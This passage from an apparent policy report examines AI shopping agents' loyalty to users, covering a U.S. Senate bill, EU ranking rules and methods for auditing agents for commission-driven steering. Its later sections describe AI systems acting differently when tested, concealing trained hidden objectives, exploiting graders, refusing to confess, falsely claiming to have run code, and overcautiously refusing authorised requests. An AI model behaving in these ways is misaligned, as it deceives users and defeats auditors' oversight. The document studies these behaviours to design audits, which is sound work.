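Warner's draft covers agents that deal with large platforms on a user's behalf in shopping, travel booking, social media or personal finance. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Its users could appoint any registered agent to shop, post or change settings for them "on the same terms as a user". The platform would have to admit the agent on fair and non-discriminatory terms, though it could set security standards and charge heavy users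 a fee proportional to its costs. If it turned an agent away on security grounds, it would have to report its reasons to the FTC, and the agent's provider could appeal.

This right of access would also protect loyalty. As described earlier, a marketplace can win concessions from an agent's provider by threatening to shut the agent out. The threat would lose most of its force if the marketplace had to let the agent in and couldn't redesign its systems to keep it out. Smaller platforms could still make such threats, but fewer users would leave an agent because it lost access to any one of these platforms.

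However, the right might not have settled Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser, such as Perplexity's. Under the bill, agents would enter through a separate connection that the platform maintains.

### What the duties would cover

The U.S. Senate draft forbids an agent from causing reasonably foreseeable harm to the user or going against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. An agent must also act with ordinary care and keep records of its actions that the user can ask to see. It may not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user specifically agrees and the other agent has the same duties.

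The draft does not ban commissions. A provider could apparently collect a $26 commission on the more expensive flight without disclosing it, as long as the agent recommended the flight for good reasons. The draft's rule is weaker than the one in the Monte Carlo case, where the secret payment was itself the breach. Adding the Stanford brief's disclosure duty would remove much of the difference.

In another respect, the draft is stricter than ordinary fiduciary law, because users could not waive the duties by contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent". A trust's beneficiary can knowingly accept a trustee's conflict of interest, but a traveller could not accept biased bookings in return for a free AI agent. This removes a choice some people might sensibly make, but it also stops providers from obtaining waivers through a consent button, which the evidence on defaults suggests nearly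 everyone would click.

One clause needs redrafting because it bans conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software, while any commissions go to the software's provider. A court would probably read the clause sensibly or rely on the ban on foreseeable harm, but a provider accused of steering would certainly raise the point. The draft does require providers to take reasonable measures to keep their agents compliant. It also holds a provider responsible for "a pattern or practice" of violations, which is close to the distinction between capture and a single act of steering.

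A duty of loyalty may also fail to cover biased search tools. If an honest assistant calls a flight-search tool that hides the $140 fare, it arguably requests information without transferring any authority, so the tool's operator may owe the traveller nothing. The assistant's provider would still have to take ordinary care, which might include checking whether the tools' operators take commissions.

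### Registration and certification

A provider would have to register with the FTC, possibly by attesting to its own compliance, before its agent could use the new access right. The FTC or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Someone who ran an agent at home for their own use would also count as a provider and have to register, which is a strange burden because such people have the least reason to steer anyone.

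An agent with a certificate in good standing would be presumed to have complied with its duties, though the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence. Certificates would therefore make cases harder to bring, and their value to users would depend on how well the certifier had tested the agent. Traditional fiduciary law often puts the burden on the fiduciary instead. Once a beneficiary shows that a trustee had a conflict of interest, the trustee generally has to justify the transaction.

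### Will it become law?

Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) lists no other sponsor and shows that the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the introduced version has the same main features, including the duties that users cannot waive and the presumption from certification. The discussion draft does not contain the phrase "duty of loyalty", but *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) uses it to summarise what agents would owe their users.

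There is no sign that the committee has acted on the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A new version may have better prospects. Democrats plan many AI bills when they take control of Congress that month, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The new bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

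Until then, Americans have to rely on general consumer law. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines require people who endorse a product to disclose connections that might affect their credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these rules should in theory apply to AI agents. But the 2024 FTC cases they describe were against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do, not companies whose agents served the wrong party.

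### What Europe requires

The European Union has no general duty of loyalty for AI agents, but it regulates paid rankings directly. Since May 2022, its consumer law has required traders that show search results to clearly disclose any advertisement or payment for a higher ranking. Sites that let consumers search offers from different sellers must also explain the main factors that determine the ranking.

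The ban covers indirect payments, including a higher commission if it specifically leads to a higher ranking, but not an ordinary listing fee that every seller pays. A comparison site like Trivago would need to clearly label an offer that it displayed prominently because of a higher payment per click. The rules apply to rankings whatever technology produces them, so they probably cover an assistant that lists three flights. It is less clear whether they cover an agent that books a flight without showing any results.

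The EU's Digital Markets Act goes beyond disclosure by forbidding "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the European Commission designates, from ranking their own products above similar ones from other companies. Genasci Smith and colleagues model their second obligation on this ban. The ban would address the British fund platforms' practice of recommending their own funds, but only on platforms big enough to be gatekeepers. It is also mainly a competition rule, so a gatekeeper that treated its own expensive hotel and a rival's equally expensive one alike could comply even if its agent ignored a cheaper room that suited the user better.

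### Would disclosure be enough?

Disclosure is much easier to legislate than loyalty, and it lets users decide for themselves. But one experiment suggests that disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar up close suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

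Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest was secret and $24 when it was disclosed. The people making the estimates discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough. Their average estimate rose from about $17 to $18, and they ended up further from the truth. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected, and partly because the disclosure made them feel entitled to be biased.

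Later experiments on disclosure were more encouraging. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose it, more of them avoided the conflict and gave better advice.

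A traveller probably feels less awkward about rejecting a chatbot's suggestion than a person's. A language model has no conscience that a disclosure could ease, but the people who write its system prompt do, and they could also strengthen the sales pitch to offset the disclosure. The 2014 result may matter most for AI assistants because a provider can refuse commissions. A provider that had to print "we earn $26 if you choose this flight" beside every recommendation might decide that the money was not worth the embarrassment.

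The label would help users less when an agent acts without showing them alternatives. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that disclosure works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and can go elsewhere. Someone who learns after the booking that the airline paid a commission still doesn't know about the $140 flight. Disclosure would therefore work better as part of a duty of loyalty than as a substitute for one. It gives providers a reason to avoid conflicts of interest and helps regulators see where to look.

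### What is the user's interest?

A duty to serve the user's interest is easy to apply when choosing between two identical flights at different prices, but most purchases are harder. Goodman notes that shoppers care about price and quality but also about status, ethics and looks, and that these aims can conflict. An agent may have to infer them from past behaviour, but someone who has bought the cheapest flight five times may want a better one for their honeymoon.

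The discussion draft handles this fairly well by referring to the user's directions and reasonable expectations instead of an objectively best choice. If the traveller asks for the cheapest flight that lands before noon, a court can check whether the agent found it. Vague requests are harder. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of "book a good hotel in New York", which could easily lead to a far more expensive booking than the user had in mind.

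A sensible rule would make the agent show the user both options whenever the request doesn't settle the choice and one of them pays the provider more. The agent could also ask what the user prefers, but Li's headphone experiment showed that an assistant can favour a sponsor through its choice of question.

### Telling a mistake from steering

Suppose the agent books a $400 hotel that pays the agent's provider a commission, and the provider says the model misjudged what "good" meant. Goodman thinks it may be hard to tell a plausible but mistaken guess from self-interest. The records that the draft requires would show which hotels the agent searched and which it booked, but Goodman warns that a model's written reasoning is not yet a reliable account of why it made a choice.

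One booking will rarely show whether an agent was disloyal. But if the agent's expensive apparent mistakes across 10,000 bookings nearly all favour hotels that pay, the provider needs a better explanation than error. The draft's reference to a pattern of violations suits this kind of evidence, though someone has to collect it.

The cause matters less if the law also requires reasonable care. A provider that knew its agent often booked overpriced hotels and did nothing could breach that duty without intending to steer users. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill leaves open how the user, the seller, the platform and the provider would share the loss from an honest error in a single booking.

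### Who enforces the duty when each loss is small?

A traveller who discovers a $10 overcharge won't hire a lawyer, and most travellers will never discover it. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore think private lawsuits alone would not hold providers to account. The discussion draft gives users no right to sue under it, but they could complain to the FTC, which could fine a provider or remove it from the register.

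The draft would count each affected user as a separate violation, which matters for deterrence. Suppose a provider makes $5 by steering each of a million users, and regulators catch one provider in ten. The fine has to exceed $50 a user, or $50 million, to make steering unprofitable. Trivago's penalty came to about 78 Australian cents for each click on a more expensive top offer, but each of those clicks had brought in at least 93 cents extra. That penalty would not have deterred a company that looked only at revenue, even one certain to be caught.

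Enforcement then depends on whether the FTC finds the violations and wants to pursue them. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that providers report harmful incidents to the FTC, including cases where an agent books an expensive partner hotel. This should bring in reports of embarrassing errors, but a provider that steers users on purpose is unlikely to report itself, so the FTC would need its own tests.

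The regulator would also need some independence. Goodman notes that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, and thinks the registration requirement may require more independence than the FTC now has. An official who can remove an agent from the register can end its guaranteed access to every large platform. A president could have a provider removed for political reasons, or protect a friendly one that steers its users.

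States could add other enforcers, because the draft overrides state laws only where they conflict with it. A state could pass its own duty of loyalty and let its attorney general enforce it, or let users sue as a group for a fixed minimum award each. At $100 a person, a case for 50,000 travellers would be worth $5 million, which is enough to interest a law firm even if each traveller had lost only $10.

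## How can outsiders check whether an agent is loyal?

A regulator needs evidence that payments changed an agent's recommendations before it can fairly fine the provider for steering. The most direct way to get that evidence is a paired test, in which an auditor repeats a request many times, changes only who pays, and compares the results.

### The paired test

For the flight to Denver, the test would work like this.

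1. Fix the request, for example "Find me a flight from Chicago to Denver next Friday".
2. Give the agent two flights that match in price, times and baggage allowance and differ only in airline.
3. For each run, decide at random whether airline A pays the provider a commission, airline B does, or neither does.
4. Start a new conversation for every run and shuffle the order of the flights, because a flight's position can sway a model's choice.
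5. Compare how often the agent picks airline A when A pays and when nobody does.

A provider can't reply, as Trivago's expert did, that a high payment is a sign of quality, because chance decided who paid.

The test needs many runs because a language model's answers vary. If the agent picks airline A with probability p₁ when nobody pays and p₂ when A pays, the number of runs needed in each arm of the test is about

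> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 means the test will wrongly flag a loyal agent one time in twenty, and the 0.84 means it will detect a real shift of the stated size four times in five.

| Share choosing airline A, without and with payment | Requests needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 380 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |

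A test needs fewer runs if it compares runs in which A pays with runs in which B pays. If the agent favours each payer equally, a five-point bias means it chooses A in 55 per cent of runs when A pays and 45 per cent when B pays. About 390 runs of each kind are enough to detect that gap.

Two equal flights make the test sensitive but can't show that the commission costs the traveller anything. In a second round, the auditor should make the flight that pays a commission $10 more expensive than the other, then $50, then $120. The price difference at which the commission stops affecting the agent's choice is a rough measure of how much it can cost a user. The auditor also needs to vary the route and the product, since 1,560 runs of one request are evidence about that request only.

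### Why outsiders can rarely run it

An outsider usually can't see the payments, let alone switch them on and off. Wu and colleagues could do both only because they had invented the booking website. A researcher might persuade a hotel to start and stop its own commission on random days, but few hotels would have much reason to agree.

Personalised answers also make agents harder to check. In the flight experiment, Gemini 3 Pro usually recommended the expensive flight to wealthier customers but rarely to poorer ones. An auditor who posed only as a fast-food worker would have found little wrong. A new account with no purchase history might also get better treatment than a customer of five years who never checks prices.

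The agent may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A test made up of 1,560 near-identical requests for a flight to Denver is also easy to recognise. A provider could deliberately program an agent to act differently when tested, or a model could learn to do so in training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to warn users of obvious dangers unless its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its replies.

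### What each kind of access adds

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mystery shopping | What the live agent recommends to an invented customer, and whether a better offer was available | Who paid, and how the agent treats real customers |
| Records that users donate | What the agent recommends to people with real histories | Who paid, and which options the agent rejected |
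| Logs of actions and rejected options | Which offers the agent saw and passed over | Who paid |
| The provider's payment ledger | Which sellers paid, and how much | What the agent would have chosen without the money |
| The system prompt | Any written instruction to favour sponsors | Preferences that come from training |
| The model itself, in a working copy of the agent | What the agent does when the payments change | Whether the live agent behaves like the copy |

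Mystery shopping and donated records need no permission from the provider, so journalists and consumer groups can use them today. These methods can show that an agent often recommends poor deals, but not whether the cause is commissions or incompetence. Donated records come from volunteers, who may be more cautious than most shoppers.

The logs and the ledger are much more useful together. An auditor with both could repeat the most revealing calculation from the Trivago case, which was how often an offer chosen over a cheaper one also paid Trivago more. The logs should include the results from outside search tools, because these may contain unlabelled advertisements.

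An instruction in the system prompt to favour certain airlines can be the clearest evidence of disloyalty. But a provider can delete that instruction the day before an audit, so the auditor needs dated copies of every version of the prompt. The absence of such an instruction is only weak evidence of loyalty, because the provider could have trained the preference into the model.

### Searching the model for a hidden preference

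In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective deliberately hidden in a model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the automated graders used in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then gave it to four teams who did not know what to look for. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it.

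*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattery, inventing citations or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained it not to confess. An AI agent then questioned the model and made ten guesses about the behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs by chatting alone, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for the tested model to continue.

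Tools that inspected the models' internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools, and one meant to make a model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. The three teams that succeeded in 2025 could also search the training data, which may explain the apparent conflict with the earlier result. An auditor may learn more about a shopping agent from its training data than from its weights.

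The AI auditor reliably found behaviours that appeared in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. A preference for sponsors should also be relatively easy to find, because it has to affect ordinary purchases to earn the provider anything. It would be harder to find if the model favoured sponsors only with customers who seemed unlikely to check.

An auditor who is allowed to retrain a copy of the model can also test for a hidden bad habit by training the copy to show it. Kane and colleagues made five models that each had a bad habit, such as omitting risks or recommending a harmful quick fix, and five matching models without it. Ten prompting methods, with 100 replies each, failed to distinguish the paired models. The researchers then trained every model on blatant examples of the habit, adjusting only 5 per cent of its weights. In all five pairs, the model that already had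 the habit then showed it more strongly than its match.

An auditor could use this method on a shopping agent by training the agent on examples of favouring a sponsor and comparing it with the same model before the provider's own training. The auditor has to suspect the right behaviour in advance and find a suitable model for comparison. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

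An agent's own explanation of why it chose a flight is weak evidence, though asking for one would be far easier. The explanation is also generated text, and it may not match what caused the choice. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the released models in the same study, sometimes claims to have run computer code that it never ran. A shopping agent could likewise claim to have compared thirty airlines when it had looked at three, and only the logs would reveal the difference. A denial is also weak evidence, because a provider could train its agent not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often confessed readily until further training taught them not to.

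### What accreditation did for comparison sites

Britain has years of experience auditing user-side agents that are funded by commissions. Ofgem, the energy regulator, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have each run a voluntary scheme for comparison sites, and sites that pass the audit can display a logo.

Energy suppliers commonly paid a price comparison site between £15 and £35 per fuel for each customer who switched, according to the CMA's *Appendix 8.3*. Ofgem's *Decision on implementing the CMA’s recommendation to remove the Whole of Market* (2018) contains rules that would have prevented much of what Trivago did. An accredited site must list tariffs from cheapest to most expensive unless the user chooses another order. It may not carry suppliers' advertisements on its comparison pages. It must name every supplier that pays it commission and explain how commissions affect the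 tariffs it shows. An independent auditor checks the site every year, on terms that Ofgem sets and at the site's expense.

The code did much less to prevent the problem at iSelect, where the best offers were missing. Under the 2015 version, sites had to show every tariff on the market unless the shopper chose a smaller selection, as lovemoney's *Ofgem sets new standards for energy comparison websites* reported. Ofgem dropped that rule in 2018 on the competition authority's advice, hoping that sites would invest more if they could leave suppliers out. A site could then show only the tariffs that earned it commission, as long as it explained this and linked to a wider comparison run by the charity Citizens Advice. Under the code, such a selection "would not amount to bias". Citizens Advice had warned that people might miss savings by relying on one site's partial list. An accredited site could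 therefore pass its audit even if it left out the cheapest tariff because the supplier paid no commission.

The findings of Ofcom's auditors are better documented. *Accreditation scheme for price comparison services* (Colville and Montakhab, 2013) describes 17 audits of nine services since 2007. Seven services won accreditation and six still had it. One site had put sponsored results at the top of its table without clearly separating them from the rest, and the auditors would not recommend accreditation until they were removed from the main table. Another marked certain packages as "Editor's Choice" without giving a reason, and a third showed only one tariff from each broadband provider.

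In 2019 Ofcom proposed replacing the outside audit with self-declarations by the sites, backed by spot checks. BT objected that sites might then weight their rankings to increase their own income. In *Digital comparison tools for telephone, broadband and pay-TV* (2020), Ofcom kept the audit and said it should concentrate on technical questions, such as whether a site's algorithm produces biased results. But Ofcom also stopped requiring sites to cover 90 per cent of their market and to sort by price by default. The scheme still had only six members, and many sites had chosen not to apply.

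These audits usefully corrected faults visible on the page. They are weaker evidence that accreditation prevents steering, because neither code requires the auditor to change a commission and check whether the ranking changes. Voluntary schemes also tend to attract the companies with the least to hide. In October 2025 the UK government announced that it would make Ofgem the direct regulator of energy brokers and comparison sites when parliamentary time allowed (*Energy Retail Market*, 2025).

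### Benchmarks for loyalty

Consumer Reports wants to test AI agents for loyalty, much as it tests how well dishwashers clean. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes the lab's plan with Consumer Reports to have a language model judge agents in simulated and real settings, and to set up an open, neutral rating service. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* adds that, besides good behaviour by the model, users need assurance about how the company running it is governed and what happens to their data.

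The Stanford side of the project commissioned an early benchmark, *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026). Greenwood looked for a promise that an auditor could test, but found that providers generally accept no duty of loyalty under the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. He therefore wrote a template contract in which a provider accepts specific duties, such as disclosing any seller payment that influences a recommendation. He gave those duties to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and tested it in 47 scenarios.

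The model passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. It typically failed by being too cautious and refusing requests the user had already authorised. Only three of the 47 scenarios tested a conflict of interest. The model passed all three, but this is weak evidence, since an agent that favoured the paying seller half the time would do the same one time in eight. The tested model was also instructed to be loyal, unlike the agents of the users most at risk. Greenwood presents the scores as properties of this set of scenarios, not as broad proof of loyalty.

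Benchmarks of competence can't show whether an agent is loyal. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), for example, assesses whether models can meet everyday consumer needs. An agent needs that competence to serve its user well, but it also makes the agent better at finding a plausible reason to buy the sponsor's product.

### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on the provider for work has a conflict of interest too. The best evidence on how to remove it comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the most polluting plants there had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees, which was less than proper measurements typically cost, so some were presumably not taking them.

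*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, on 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system, and the researchers made four changes for the rest.

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
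- They sent independent engineers to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors more.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The changes cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest reductions.

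The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but there are good reasons to keep them together. If auditors are assigned at random but the fee is too low, they can't afford to do the work. Without back-checks, they can pocket a higher fee without doing the work, and back-checks do less if a reputation for leniency still wins customers. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other industries, but an auditor of AI agents would face much the same temptation.

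Credit rating agencies still work largely under the old arrangement. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia (2011) of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got agencies to agree to be paid upfront. A borrower can then no longer withhold the fee over a bad grade, but it can still take its next bond to a more generous agency.

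Ofcom's scheme is closer to the Gujarat design than Ofgem's is. Ofcom hires the auditor and recovers part of the cost from sites through fixed fees, which in 2020 were £13,775 for a larger site's first audit and £8,500 for each renewal. A site therefore can't choose a lenient auditor, but no second auditor repeats the work. Who hires and pays the certifier would also matter under Senator Warner's bill, which would presume that a certified agent had complied with its duties.

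### An audit for one shopping agent

A regulator could combine these pieces into a workable audit. The regulator would charge every provider a levy, assign an auditor at random from an approved list and pay the auditor a flat fee whatever the result. The provider would supply its logs, its payment ledger and a working copy of its agent with the same model, system prompt and tools.

The auditor would take 1,600 real shopping requests from users who had agreed to share them, and include their purchase histories to keep the answers personalised. The copy would handle each request twice, once with the commissions in the ledger and once with every commission set to zero. The auditor would then compare how often the agent chose the better-paying product and how much more users spent for the same quality.

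That comparison would miss a preference that past commissions had trained into the model, because setting commissions to zero today would not remove it. The auditor could look for one by swapping the sellers' names on otherwise identical offers. If the agent still favours the airline that has paid most over the years, the provider would need to explain why. A separate search of the market would show whether the agent's tools had left out cheaper offers before they reached the model.

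The copy might also behave better than the live agent. To check, mystery shoppers would use ordinary accounts to send about 400 requests of the same kinds over several months, enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points. A second auditor would repeat a fifth of the work without warning. Auditors would repeat the whole audit at unannounced times and after any major change to the model, because Ofcom's 18-month interval is far too long for software that a provider can change overnight.

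Auditors should publish how much commissions cost the average user and how uncertain that figure is. With 1,600 runs per arm, the margin of error on the agent's choices is about 3.5 percentage points, so a test that finds no bias could still have missed a smaller one. Even a small bias can be lucrative. If a provider handles 10 million bookings a year and shifts 2 per cent of them to a flight with a $26 commission, it earns an extra $5.2 million. Catching a two-point shift would take about 9,800 runs per arm. Mystery shoppers could hardly manage that many, but an auditor with a working copy of the agent could run both arms for $9,800, at 50 cents of computing per run.
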